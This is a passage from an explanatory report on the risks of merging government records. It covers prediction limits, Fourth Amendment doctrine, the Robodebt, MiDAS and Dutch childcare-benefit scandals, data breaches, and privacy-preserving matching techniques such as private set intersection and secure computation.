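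A contest in the Netherlands tested that argument. *Births are difficult to predict* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes how 147 researchers tried to predict which residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. Some used a survey, while others used national registers of the whole population, with data on taxes, jobs, benefits, housing, schooling and family ties. Those using the registers could train their models on about 4 million people.

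The main measure was the F1 score, which combines the share of actual births a model finds with the share of its predicted births that happen, and has a maximum of 1. The best register model scored 0.59, about three times the score of a simple model using a few facts such as age and education. The best model identified 64 percent of the people who had a child, but only 55 percent of the people it picked had one. A version of life2vec and a language model adapted to the register data each scored 0.57, slightly below an older method based on decision trees.

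More data would probably not have helped much, because the best register model improved very little after the first 100,000 cases. The best survey model scored 0.76, although it learned from only about 1,000 people whose outcomes were known. The survey had a higher share of parents, which made a good score easier to get, but the model still scored 0.63 after the researchers adjusted for this. The survey's main advantage was that it included a question about whether people planned to have a child. A model using only that answer scored 0.64 before the adjustment. In a separate test, combining the sources by adding register predictions to the survey model raised its score from 0.63 to 0.68.

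Sivak and colleagues also simulated the chance involved in conception, pregnancy and failed contraception, and estimated that a perfect model would score between 0.88 and 0.96 on the register data. Biological chance therefore explains only part of the gap.

Future predictions may be more accurate. The organizers left out the most sensitive medical records, which a merged American database might include, and language models have improved since the contest ended in October 2024. *LifeSentence* (2026) reports that a language model trained on the life histories of about 65,000 people outperformed traditional models across 18 tasks. But a model can outperform older models that do badly and still not predict well, and no model can learn from a death or job loss that hasn't happened yet.

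### What weak predictions are good for

A prediction doesn't have to be very accurate to save an agency time. About 15 percent of people in the Dutch registers had a child, compared with 55 percent of those the best model predicted would. With a tool that worked as well for wrong payments, auditors would find several times as many as they would by checking the same number of cases at random. Past fraud may also be easier to detect than a future event is to predict, and auditors can confirm it by looking at documents.

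The same tool is much less reliable when it looks for something rare. The Dutch model wrongly flagged about 9 percent of the people who didn't have a child. Suppose a fraud model had the same error rates and 1 percent of claimants were cheating. Among 100,000 claimants, it would catch 640 of the 1,000 cheats and wrongly flag about 8,900 honest people, so only about 7 percent of the people it flagged would be guilty. Many of the voters SAVE flags turn out to be citizens for the same reason.

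### The harm from a wrong inference

False inferences can also harm people, though privacy is often described as protection against others learning the truth. An official who wrongly believes that the nurse has a drinking problem will treat her as if she had one. He might question her fitness to care for a grandchild or look harder at her benefit claims, and she might never learn why.

A wrong inference can also be harder to correct than a wrong record. If Social Security has the wrong birth date for a woman, she can send a birth certificate. If a model draws a false conclusion about her from three accurate entries, one of them for liver tests, she has no entry to correct, and the conclusion may not count as a record under the Privacy Act. To disprove it, she might have to explain the real reason for the tests, which would give the government more private information than it had before.

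Wrong inferences are most likely to harm people whose lives differ from the pattern the model learned. The data did not include Lola's neighbor or the basement where Charles took his classes, and every large database leaves out similar details. A caseworker who talks to the person may discover them.

### Does the Constitution protect the whole picture?

Every entry in the drinking example could be lawful for some agency to hold, but lawyers disagree about whether the Constitution protects what the entries reveal when combined. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, and police generally need a warrant to search for evidence of a crime. Under the "mosaic theory", courts should consider the combined effect of the information the government collects. Stevens & Lee's *Chatrie and the Future of Digital Privacy* compares each piece of information to a tile that reveals little until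 someone sees it with the others.

The theory's best support comes from cases about tracking people's movements. In *United States v. Jones* (2012), five justices agreed that following a car with a GPS device could be a search, although the Court based its decision on the police's physical trespass on the car. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court held that obtaining seven days of a person's cell-phone location records was a search. In both cases, justices recognized that a long record of someone's movements reveals much more than a single trip does.

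The Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) made the mosaic theory less important for location data. Police investigating a bank robbery had made Google provide information about phones near the bank, including two hours of movements for some of them. The government argued that this was too little information to count as a search. The Court disagreed, reasoning that the Fourth Amendment applies regardless of "the quality or quantity of information" the government obtains. Stevens & Lee suggest that the case may end the mosaic theory in practice, because judges no longer have to decide how much information the government must gather before it counts as a search.

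That helps people whose phones police want to track, but it may not help people whose records the government merges. If quantity doesn't matter, the nurse can't easily argue that unprotected records become protected once an agency has enough of them. She would have to show that the government conducted a search at some point.

The government would reply that it didn't. *Chatrie* was about data that police demanded from a company, while a merged database contains records that agencies already have. The Supreme Court also repeated an old rule that whether a search is lawful depends on the circumstances when it starts, not on what it finds. On that view, drawing a new conclusion from lawfully held files isn't a search, just as a detective doesn't conduct a search by thinking about old evidence.

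Another obstacle is the third-party doctrine, under which people generally lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they give to someone else, such as a bank. The Court refused to apply the doctrine to phone location data, partly because people can't take part in modern life without a phone. Just Security's *Fencing with Fourth Amendment* notes that the Court has still not fully explained why location data gets more protection than bank records. Justice Samuel Alito asked in his dissent where the boundary between the two now lies.

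That uncertainty could help someone challenging a merged database. The law requires a person to file a tax return, whereas she can choose a different bank, so it is hard to say that she voluntarily gave up her privacy in the return. The Court also worried in *Chatrie* about the government having "a virtual panopticon with which to scrutinize its citizens' activities", meaning a system that lets it watch anyone at any time. It reasoned that police don't make such a system harmless by taking only a small part of the data. An agency that can search everyone's joined records has a similar power, even if it looks at only a few people.

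These arguments are reasonable, but to adopt them, courts would have to extend rulings about collecting information to cover combining it. The Supreme Court came close to accepting this idea in its 1989 ruling on practical obscurity, but it was interpreting a public records law and didn't create a constitutional right.

The executive branch has accepted a version of the mosaic argument in restricting foreign access to data. *Taking the Wrong Lesson from China's AI Strategy*, by Aaronson and Moreno, points out that the Trump administration has limited foreign adversaries' access to bulk health, financial and location data about Americans because large collections can threaten national security. These rules are hard to reconcile with any claim that combining records creates no new risk, although the government can fairly say that it has more right to Americans' records than a hostile state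 does.

*Chatrie* also leaves open whether the government can buy data that it would need a warrant to demand. Just Security notes that information from data brokers might reveal as much as a warrant to Google, or more. If an agency bought a year of phone location data and joined it to its own files, it could learn that the nurse visits a psychiatrist every Tuesday without opening any medical bills.

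## Errors, breaches and new uses of pooled records

Joined records can do harm even if nobody uses them to infer or predict anything. An agency can act on an entry that is correct but doesn't answer the agency's question, a thief can steal many kinds of records at once, and a later government can use the records for a purpose nobody mentioned when they were collected.

### Accurate for one purpose only

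Agencies usually keep their records only as accurate as their own work requires. A tax office needs to know what someone earned in a year but seldom in which weeks, while an unemployment office pays benefits by the week. An unemployment office that relies on a correct yearly total can still draw the wrong conclusion about a particular week. For a similar reason, Social Security's old citizenship codes led SAVE to flag citizens. Linkage errors, which can add a stranger's wages to the total, are a separate problem.

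Checking a whole population makes even rare mistakes numerous. Suppose an agency checks 100 million people, of whom 10,000 are truly ineligible for something. Its system catches 95 percent of those 10,000 and wrongly flags only 0.1 percent of everyone else:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ineligible | 9,500 | 500 | 10,000 |
| Eligible | 99,990 | 99,890,010 | 99,990,000 |
| Total | 109,490 | 99,890,510 | 100,000,000 |

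The system classifies about 99.9 percent of people correctly, but only about 9 percent of the people it flags are ineligible. For half its flags to be correct, it could wrongly flag at most about 1 eligible person in 10,500.

The share of flags that are correct depends heavily on how common the problem is. If 1 million of the 100 million people were ineligible, the same system would flag about 950,000 people correctly and 99,000 wrongly, so more than 90 percent of its flags would be correct. Matching therefore works much better for common problems, such as small overpayments, than for rare ones, such as noncitizens on voter rolls.

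An agency can also make good use of a system whose flags are mostly wrong if it checks them. At an hour per case, about 60 full-time employees could review all 109,490 flags in a year, which is far less work than reviewing 100 million people. But the reviewers need information that the computer didn't have. If they look only at the yearly total the computer used, they will probably make the same mistake.

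### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from about July 2015 to November 2019, shows what can happen when an agency treats a flag as a debt. The government wanted to recover welfare payments from people who had underreported their wages. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how the scheme worked:

1. The welfare department took a person's annual income from tax records and divided it evenly among the 26 fortnights of the year.
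2. It compared this average with the income the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits.
3. If the average was higher, it invited the person to prove that they had not underreported their income.
4. If they didn't prove it, the department demanded repayment.

Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. She truthfully reported no income while on benefits, and her tax record correctly showed A$26,000 for the year. The department would have averaged that to A$1,000 a fortnight and inferred that she had hidden this amount in each of the 13 fortnights when she earned nothing.

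She could have cleared herself with old payslips, if she still had them. But the scheme went back to the 2010–11 tax year, so people might have needed evidence more than five years old. The government collected what it said they owed by reducing their later benefits, taking their tax refunds, and recovering money from their bank accounts.

According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,100 each on average. It recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. Justice Jonathan Beach called the Robodebt scheme "a fiasco in public administration" and wrote that many deaths connected to the debts had been documented.

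Several safeguards failed. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with social security law, but the proposal that went to the cabinet in 2015 didn't mention averaging. A tribunal repeatedly rejected averaging as proof of a debt, which helped some people who appealed, but the government continued the scheme. The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, concluded in April 2017 that the system was operating lawfully. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that a senior official had intentionally misled that investigation.

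The Royal Commission, a public inquiry, reported in 2023 that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", as quoted by Albanese in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The inquiry referred six people to the anti-corruption body, which found in 2026 that two had engaged in serious corrupt conduct and four had not. That body did not refer the two for prosecution because it lacked enough admissible evidence.

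The government has refunded or canceled the debts. It also paid about A$112 million under a first settlement and agreed to pay another A$475 million under a second, which the court approved in June 2026. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* says payments based on individual assessments should begin in mid-2028, more than eight years after the scheme ended.

If the department had received each person's pay by fortnight, it could have compared figures for the same period and avoided the arithmetic mistake, so Robodebt is partly an argument for sharing more detailed records. But even with those records, the department would still have had to prove a debt before collecting it.

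### MiDAS

Michigan had already made a similar mistake with its unemployment benefits. In October 2013 the state began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which compared what people said on their claims with what employers reported. People the system had accused sued, and a 2018 ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc*, summarizes their allegations. They alleged that MiDAS spread a person's quarterly earnings evenly over every week of the quarter, so someone who truthfully reported a week without pay could look dishonest.

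The software then sent each person it had flagged an online questionnaire that didn't explain why they were under suspicion. One question asked whether they had intentionally given false information to get benefits. People had ten days to respond. Some never saw the questionnaire because it went to an online account they had stopped using after their benefits ended.

According to an appeals court ruling reproduced by FindLaw, the agency made these decisions using "logic trees", or fixed chains of if-then rules. Failing to return the questionnaire led to a finding of fraud. The penalty was four times the overpayment, so a person who had supposedly received $3,000 too much would owe $15,000, including the repayment. The state could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

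In 2017 the state reviewed 62,784 fraud findings that people had not appealed. The State of Michigan's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives these results:

| How the agency decided | Cases | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| By computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

Altogether the state reversed about 44,000 findings, or 70 percent. It said that in most of these cases the person had been overpaid but had not intended to commit fraud. MiDAS was therefore better at finding overpayments than the reversal rate suggests. Its worst fault was to treat a failure to respond as evidence of intent, because intent cannot be established by comparing wage records.

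The lower reversal rate for cases that investigators handled suggests that human review helped, although the agency may have sent them different kinds of cases. Even so, the rate was still high. The plaintiffs alleged that, after August 2015, staff who were supposed to oversee the system exercised no more discretion than the computer did.

Michigan agreed in 2022 to pay $20 million to settle a case over what the state described as false accusations and the wrongful seizure of people's assets (State of Michigan, 2022). Bridge Michigan reports that a judge gave final approval 15 months later. The state also passed a law forbidding fraud findings based solely on discrepancies identified by a computer.

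The federal matching rules address the averaging mistake by requiring an agency to verify when a person had the income. But they generally don't apply when a state compares its own records.

### The Dutch childcare-benefit scandal

The Dutch tax office pays a benefit that helps parents afford childcare. DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) reports that between 2004 and 2019 the office wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud. It stopped their benefits and ordered them to repay everything they had ever received, sometimes because of very small mistakes.

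The Dutch benefits office chose which claims to check partly by using a risk model that considered whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The country's data protection authority ruled in 2020 that this was discriminatory. The model influenced whom officials investigated, but the punishments were severe because laws and policies treated honest mistakes much like deliberate fraud. A more accurate model would still have exposed parents who made minor errors to the same punishments.

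A first Dutch inquiry concluded in 2020 that the authorities had breached basic principles of the rule of law, according to the House of Representatives' *Parliamentary committee of inquiry into Fraud Policy and Public Service*. The government resigned the next month. The House's report on a second inquiry, *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law", 2024), found that agencies had violated people's rights to privacy and equal treatment when using data to fight fraud. Agencies made the harm worse by sharing "unsubstantiated risk scores" and data they had processed unlawfully. An official who receives a score from another agency may treat it as a fact, even if nobody can say what it was based on.

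The second inquiry also blamed budget rules. Agencies had counted on recovering money from wrongly paid benefits, which gave them a reason to look for fraud "even where none existed". Governments that justify merging databases by the expected savings could create the same incentive.

By the end of 2025, 69,577 people had applied for compensation, and the government had recognized 43,753 parents as victims, according to the Dutch Ministry of Finance's progress report, *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026). The government had awarded these parents an average of about €40,400 each, or nearly €1.8 billion in total.

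The count of victims may be too low or too high. A first check of the files missed about 14,740 parents, roughly a third of those the government eventually recognized. Officials identified them in a fuller review that used more information and gave parents more room to tell their story. But the Dutch Ministry of Finance's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), a letter to parliament, acknowledges press reports that some people may have received too much compensation.

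More than 1,600 children of affected parents went into care, according to DutchNews.nl. The demands to repay benefits may not have caused every removal, since some families had other problems. But debts of tens of thousands of euros could make those problems much worse.

### Why a breach of joined records is worse

Unlike errors, which harm people when officials use records as the government intended, breaches harm people when someone else obtains the records. Suppose ten agencies each hold a different kind of record on the same 300 million people, and each has a 2 percent chance of a total breach in any year. The chance that at least one agency suffers a breach is about 18 percent, but a thief who breaks into one system gets only one kind of record.

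If the government moves everything into a single store with the same 2 percent risk, breaches become rarer, but each one exposes all ten kinds of records. The average number of records stolen per year stays at 60 million, but the worst single breach is ten times as large.

The average understates the danger because stolen records can do more harm in combination. A Social Security number is more useful to a thief who also has the person's birth date, bank account and mother's maiden name. The retired nurse's psychiatric bills are more useful for blackmail if the same file gives her phone number and her relatives' addresses. A store of everyone's records is also a more attractive target, so its risk of a breach might be higher than 2 percent.

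The risk also depends on whether the government closes the old systems. If it copies their contents into a central store and keeps the originals running, thieves have eleven targets instead of ten, and the average annual loss doubles to 120 million records. A hub that queries the original systems live avoids the extra copy, but someone who steals the password of a user with broad access may be able to reach every system connected to the hub.

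### The personnel records breach

In 2015, the Office of Personnel Management disclosed the best-known federal example of a breach of pooled records. Hackers had stolen personnel files on 4.2 million current and former federal employees and, in a related breach, background investigation records on 21.5 million people. About 1.8 million of those 21.5 million had not applied for a background check and were mainly applicants' spouses or partners. The hackers also stole about 5.6 million sets of fingerprints.

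Those background files combined the kinds of facts that agencies otherwise keep apart. An applicant for a security clearance may have to describe debts, drug use, foreign contacts, relatives and some mental health treatment. The government collects these details to judge whether someone could blackmail the applicant, so a foreign spy service can use the same file to find ways to pressure that person. James Clapper, then the director of national intelligence, called China the leading suspect. Victims could not change their fingerprints or family histories as they could a password.

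The breach also supports the case for modern, centralized systems. The agency's director told Congress that some of its networks were too old to encrypt. Protecting many old systems takes many security teams, and some of those teams maintain software that few engineers still understand. One modern system could have a better-paid team, stronger checks on who logs in, and a complete record of what each user opened. In the ten-agency example, replacing the old systems with a central store that had a 0.5 percent risk would reduce the average annual loss by three quarters.

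But encryption alone might not have helped, because the hackers had valid login details and the system would have decrypted the files for them. The benefit of modernizing also doesn't depend on joining records. The government can replace an old tax system and an old benefits system without giving anyone access to both.

### The copy of Social Security's central file

In August 2025 Charles Borges, the Social Security Administration's chief data officer, complained to Congress and the Office of Special Counsel about a new copy of Numident, the file of information that people give when they apply for a Social Security card. Michigan Public (2025) reports his allegation that a former senior DOGE official at the agency had copied the names, birthdays and Social Security numbers of more than 300 million Americans to a private part of the agency's cloud, and that other former DOGE employees had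 access to it.

Borges called this "effectively a live copy" of Numident in an insecure environment. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), his complaint said agency officials had no way to track who could use it. He warned that if criminals gained access, Americans could face widespread identity theft and lose health care and food benefits.

The agency replied that it had kept the data in a "long-standing environment" that was "walled off from the Internet". FedScoop also quotes a spokesperson who said the agency was "not aware of any compromise".

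Much of the complaint is consistent with the agency's reply. Borges was concerned that the copy was outside the agency's usual oversight. CPO Magazine's *Whistleblower Report Claims DOGE Uploaded Social Security Data to Vulnerable Cloud Server* notes that he did not claim anyone had exposed it to the open internet. Blocking access from the internet protects the file from many outsiders but does little to stop an employee who already has access. If nobody recorded who opened the copy, the agency's statement that it knew of no compromise is weak evidence that there wasn't one.

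The agency later admitted in court that it couldn't tell what DOGE staff had shared through an outside company's servers. That admission makes Borges's concern more credible, though it doesn't prove his particular claims.

There is less evidence for the separate allegation that a former DOGE engineer took Social Security data to a new job. Rep. Larson's office summarizes a newspaper report that the engineer told colleagues he had two databases, covering more than 500 million living and dead people, with at least one on a thumb drive. The agency said that it, the engineer and his new employer had all "strongly refuted" the claim, which came from one anonymous source. Even if the claim is false, the risk of copying is real, because a thumb drive can now hold records that would once have filled rooms on paper.

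Smaller systems can also expose personal data. Bridge Michigan reports that a fault in Michigan's MiDAS may have let some users see the names and Social Security numbers of nearly 1.9 million workers, almost 40 percent of the state's workforce.

### Wartime use of the census

A government can also harm people by putting accurate, secure records to a new use. In 1942 the US Army removed about 120,000 people of Japanese ancestry from the West Coast and confined them in camps. About two thirds were American citizens. The Census Bureau helped the Army plan the removal by producing tables from the 1940 census that showed where people of Japanese ancestry lived, in some places block by block.

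Those tables named nobody, and the confidentiality law of the time did not forbid them. Congress then weakened the law in March 1942 by passing the Second War Powers Act, which let the secretary of commerce give other agencies individual census answers for use in the war. In 2007 the researchers William Seltzer and Margo Anderson reported finding documents showing that the bureau had used this power. In August 1943 the bureau gave the Treasury the names and addresses of 79 people of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area, about a week after the Treasury secretary asked for them.

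People who answered the 1940 census could not have foreseen the law Congress passed in 1942, and they couldn't take back their answers. The episode supports Gallagher's warning about what later officials might do with a National Data Center.

It is still an extreme case. The country was at war, and Congress let the exception lapse in 1947. Title 13 now protects census answers much more strongly. A person deciding whether to answer truthfully has to weigh those decades of protection against the possibility that a future Congress will change the rule.

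### What happened to tax filing

The government's use of tax records to find immigrants gives people a recent reason to make that calculation. Workers who can't get a Social Security number can pay tax with an Individual Taxpayer Identification Number (ITIN). According to Brookings, the IRS used to assure ITIN holders that it wouldn't share their data, but ICE has since sought data on as many as 7 million taxpayers. The IRS gave Homeland Security personal data on thousands of immigrants by mistake, according to a court filing described in Bloomberg Government's *IRS Mistakenly Shares Data on Thousands of Immigrants With ICE* (2026).

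Some tax preparers reported fewer clients in the 2026 filing season. AllSides' *Drop in immigrant tax filings may cost government billions* (2026) describes a bilingual firm in Maryland that lost more than 550 regular clients, about 15 percent of its total. In KERO 23ABC's *Tax Season 2026* (2026), a preparer in California's Central Valley said that she had lost about a third of her clients and that callers were afraid to give their addresses. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports a "marked decline" in the number of immigrants willing to file.

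These accounts are good evidence that some people stopped using their usual preparers, but they don't show how many people stopped filing nationwide. Some clients may have gone to another preparer or left the United States. Reporters may also be more likely to interview preparers who have lost clients. Just after the April deadline, Hastings (2026), a columnist with the immigrant advocacy group America's Voice, wrote that it was still unclear whether fear had affected filing.

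The effect of data sharing is also hard to separate from that of immigration enforcement generally. ICE made nearly 20,000 arrests in Maryland, Virginia and Washington, D.C., from the start of Trump's second term through early March 2026, almost five times as many as in the last full year of the Biden administration. Congress also took away tax benefits from some immigrant parents, which gave them less reason to file tax returns.

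An earlier drop in filing shows that fear can spread without any large transfer of data. New Hampshire Public Radio (2017) reported that tax services in the San Francisco Bay Area saw about 20 percent fewer people filing with ITINs, although the IRS still could not share their information except in limited circumstances. The sharing since 2025 may have contributed to the recent decline, but researchers need a comparison before they can say how much of it the sharing caused.

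In *Trump’s Immigration Crackdown Could Cost Up to $479bn in Lost Taxes*, Asenjo Dominguez reports the largest figure in the debate, a projection that the government could lose up to $479 billion in revenue over ten years. This upper estimate depends on how many people stop paying taxes and for how long. IRS counts of ITIN returns by year and county would provide a much firmer basis for an estimate, especially if researchers could compare places with similar arrest rates but different awareness of the data sharing.

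Supporters of enforcement can reasonably reply that the government shouldn't have to ignore a deportation order to keep someone paying taxes. But people the government has no plan to deport may also withdraw from the tax system. Hastings writes that authorized immigrants share the fear, and many families include both citizens and people without legal status.

### Avoiding benefits

People may avoid benefits for the same reason. In a 2018 survey by the Urban Institute, a research organization, about one in seven adults in immigrant families said that they or a relative had avoided a public benefit for fear of hurting their chances of a green card. Their answers concerned a proposed immigration rule, not data sharing, and people's reports of why they avoided a program are less reliable than enrollment records. Still, the answers suggest that families will give up help when they expect one agency's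 records to affect another agency's decision.

In July 2025 Congress narrowed the categories of immigrants who qualify for Medicaid and food aid, so a fall in enrollment since then could reflect ineligibility as well as fear. Citizen children in immigrant families would be a better test, because the restrictions on immigrants did not change the children's eligibility. If their enrollment fell more where states had handed over applicants' records than where courts had blocked the transfer, data sharing would be a likely cause.

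When people stop giving the government information, their records become less useful to the agencies that wanted to share them. If someone stops filing tax returns and then moves, the IRS may still have their old address. An immigration officer who relies on it may knock on the door of the family who moved in afterward.

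## Getting the benefits of matching without pooling the records

Matching records saves the government money, and supporters of consolidation can argue that the savings justify joining records even if this causes errors, breaches and fear. But an agency often needs only one fact from another agency's file, or a total from many files. Privacy-enhancing technologies can often supply this by computing an answer from several datasets without giving any party all the data.

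### How much money is at stake

An improper payment is one that the government should not have made or that it made in the wrong amount. According to GAO's *Improper Payments*, agencies estimated that they made $186 billion of these payments in fiscal year 2025:

| Type | Meaning | Billions |
|---|---|---|
| Overpayment | The government paid too much | $153.1 |
| Unknown | The paperwork is too thin for anyone to tell | $14.3 |
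| Underpayment | The government paid too little | $10.0 |
| Technically improper | The right person got the right amount, but the agency broke a rule | $8.4 |

The true total is probably higher, because some high-risk programs have no estimate. One is the cash assistance program TANF, for which the health department can't require states to report the necessary data.

Fraud is different because it requires a willful lie. If a clerk enters the retired nurse's earnings twice and pays her too little, the payment is improper but nobody has committed fraud.

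GAO's *Fraud Risk Management* (2024) estimated that fraud cost the government $233 billion to $521 billion a year, based on data from fiscal years 2018 through 2022. GAO collected data from 12 agencies responsible for about 90 percent of federal spending commitments. It divided fraud into cases confirmed in a formal proceeding, suspected cases that had been detected, and undetected cases. No data exist on undetected fraud, so GAO modeled it using what it knew about the detected cases. It then ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with values drawn at random from plausible ranges. The published range covers the middle 90 percent of the results.

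The fraud estimate is larger than the total for improper payments, even though every fraudulent payment is improper, because the two figures come from different methods. Reviewers looking for improper payments check whether documents are present, not whether they are forged, and they cover only some programs.

OMB called the fraud estimate implausible. It argued that if spending it considered safe, such as interest on the national debt, is excluded, the upper figure implies an unbelievable rate of fraud in the rest. GAO replied that the upper figure reflects risky periods such as the pandemic, and that OMB had no data showing that the excluded spending was safe. OMB's criticism has some merit, because much of the estimate depends on assumptions about undetected fraud. But even the lower figure is more than any agency outside the eight largest committed to spend in 2022.

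The best argument for matching is unemployment insurance fraud during the pandemic, which GAO estimated at between $100 billion and $135 billion from April 2020 to May 2023. Quickly comparing claims across states could catch a criminal who uses one stolen identity to seek benefits in several of them.

### What the Treasury's checks have found

Death records have produced the clearest savings. Until December 2023, the Treasury's Do Not Pay system had only a partial list of deaths that left out the records states supply. Congress then let it use Social Security's full file for three years. According to GAO's *Social Security Death Data* (2026), the Treasury estimated that the full file helped it prevent, identify or recover $113.5 million in 2024, at a cost of $4.6 million. Congress has since made this access permanent, starting on December 27, 2026.

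The Treasury also began checking payments against death records just before sending them. In fiscal year 2026 it screened more than 1.1 billion payments and returned about 13,500 of them, worth $175 million, according to *Treasury Expands Do Not Pay to 99% of Federal Programs*. It returned about 1 payment in 81,000, and their total value was roughly a thousandth of the improper payments agencies estimated for the previous year.

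Some of the returned payments may have been correct. U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Successfully Implements New Safeguard to Stop Payments to Deceased Individuals* explains that the agencies that originated them review them. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Defense Department has found that most of its Do Not Pay matches are false. For example, a living contractor's taxpayer number can be the same as a dead person's Social Security number.

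Comparing states' benefit rolls identified about $1.3 billion in improper payments in fiscal year 2025, according to *Statement of Renata Miskell*, the Treasury's testimony to a House subcommittee (Miskell, 2026).

The U.S. Treasury says it and Do Not Pay together helped "prevent, identify, and recover" $11.7 billion that year, about 6 percent of the estimated improper payments. Identifying a bad payment doesn't bring the money back, so the actual savings were probably smaller. Of the 48 agencies that reported using Do Not Pay in fiscal year 2024, 15 said it was not effective for them.

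### How much of the gain needs a shared store

The Congressional Research Service calculated that agencies attributed $765.8 billion in overpayments from fiscal years 2021 through 2024 to problems with access to data. Of that, $556.6 billion, or 73 percent, came from failures to check data that the agency could already reach, so better procedures would have helped more than a new consolidated database. The Small Business Administration, for instance, gave more than $145 million in loans and grants to recipients who appeared in databases it was supposed to check.

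The other 27 percent involved data that an agency couldn't obtain or that didn't exist. The Earned Income Tax Credit, which supports low-paid workers, had an estimated $21 billion in improper payments in fiscal year 2025, nearly a third of what it paid out. Eligibility often depends on how much of the year a child lived with a parent, and no known database records that, so merging every federal file would not supply it.

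Wider access would still have some value. Miskell testified that the Treasury had tested 19 new datasets that could prevent about $28 billion in improper payments, and asked Congress to remove legal barriers to several sources. But access to a source can mean permission to query it without receiving a copy of its contents.

A shared database is most useful when investigators don't know what they are looking for. For example, a criminal ring might direct payments from ten programs to one bank account, with each claim looking normal by itself. The Treasury is well placed to search for such patterns because it already sends most federal payments, and it doesn't need anyone's medical notes to do so.

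### Asking a yes-or-no question

When an agency needs to check one person, it can often reveal the least by sending a question and getting back only a yes or no. The Treasury's Do Not Pay system partly works this way. GAO notes that the Treasury holds the full death file but gives other agencies only the results of a match.

The Treasury wants Congress to allow similar checks of tax data, which section 6103 now restricts. Miskell proposed questions such as "Was the individual reported to be a victim of identity theft?" Another would ask whether someone's income in a given year was at or below a certain amount. If the nurse applied for a benefit with an income limit, the check might work like this:

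1. The benefit office sends the IRS her name, Social Security number, the tax year and the program's income limit.
2. The IRS confirms that the law allows this office to ask, then looks up her income.
3. The IRS replies only "yes" or "no", and both agencies log the exchange.

The benefit office never sees her tax return, although the IRS learns that she applied for the benefit.

Each yes-or-no answer reveals little, but an official who can choose the income limit in each question can use a series of answers to work out a person's exact income. The official first asks whether the person's income was at most $65,535, then halves the remaining range with each further question. Seventeen answers are enough to identify any income between $0 and $131,071 to the dollar. The IRS can prevent this by accepting only the limits in a program's rules and refusing repeated questions about the same person.

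Errors in the source records would remain. If Homeland Security had asked Social Security whether the nurse's sister was a citizen, Social Security would have wrongly answered "no" because of an outdated code. GAO has found that poor validation rules contributed to quality problems in data that the government uses to track and check payments.

### Comparing two lists without showing them

Suppose Ohio and Michigan want to find people who claim food aid in both states. Ohio's list contains Ana, Ben and Cho, while Michigan's contains Ben, Dee and Eli. Private set intersection lets Ohio learn that Ben is on both lists without either state seeing the other's remaining names.

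A simpler idea is for both states to scramble each Social Security number with the same public formula and compare the results. This gives little protection. There are only a billion possible nine-digit numbers, so a computer can scramble all of them and look up who is on the list. Each state therefore needs a secret as well:

1. Both states use a public formula to turn each person's Social Security number into a starting number.
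2. Ohio secretly chooses the power 3, and Michigan secretly chooses 7.
3. Each state raises its starting numbers to its secret power, divides by 101 and sends the other state only the remainders.
4. Each state does the same to the numbers it received, using its own secret power. Michigan returns Ohio's numbers in their original order.
5. Ohio looks for final numbers that appear on both lists.

| Person | List | Starting number | After one state's power | After both powers |
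|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Ohio | 5 | 24 | 16 |
| Ben | Ohio | 12 | 11 | **29** |
| Cho | Ohio | 20 | 21 | 82 |
| Ben | Michigan | 12 | 38 | **29** |
| Dee | Michigan | 33 | 96 | 77 |
| Eli | Michigan | 47 | 64 | 49 |

Ben's two entries both end as 29 because the order of the powers doesn't matter. Raising 12 to the power 3 and then 7 gives the same remainder as raising it to the power 7 and then 3. Ohio knows that 29 was second on its own list, so it knows the match is Ben. It sees 77 and 49 but can't tell whose they are.

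Anyone could break this example by trying a few powers, but real systems use numbers so large that no known method can recover the secret in a practical time. These systems can still be fast. In 2016 the cryptographer Vladimir Kolesnikov and three colleagues reported comparing two lists of about a million items each in 3.8 seconds, using a different version of the technique.

The basic method finds only exact matches, so it would miss Ben if one digit were mistyped. Probabilistic linkage, which tolerates such mistakes, is harder to do privately. Ohio could also cheat by adding people to its list who never applied for food aid. If it entered all billion possible numbers, it would recover Michigan's whole list. Someone has to check that the lists contain only genuine applicants. The states must also ask Ben what happened before they stop his payments, because he may have moved.

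### Calculating with numbers that nobody can see

Some decisions depend on a sum of figures from several agencies. Secure multiparty computation lets organizations calculate a result together while each keeps its own figures hidden.

Suppose the nurse receives $9,000 a year from Social Security, $4,000 from Veterans Affairs and a federal pension of $6,000. Each agency splits its figure into three random-looking parts and sends one part to each of three computers. The parts add up to the original figure once everyone drops any multiple of 100,000:

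| Payment | Amount | Computer 1 | Computer 2 | Computer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Security | 9,000 | 52,000 | 31,000 | 26,000 |
| Veterans Affairs | 4,000 | 17,000 | 68,000 | 19,000 |
| Federal pension | 6,000 | 45,000 | 23,000 | 38,000 |
| Column total | | 14,000 | 22,000 | 83,000 |

Each computer adds up its own column, again dropping multiples of 100,000, and publishes the total. The three totals add up to 119,000, and dropping 100,000 leaves her true income of $19,000. Even someone who controlled two of the computers could not work out any one payment from the parts those computers received. With additional steps, the computers could reveal only whether her income is below a program's limit. This makes the calculation slower because the computers must exchange many more messages.

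Simple uses of secure computation have been practical for years. In 2008 about 1,200 Danish farmers used it in an auction of sugar-beet contracts, and the calculation took about half an hour.

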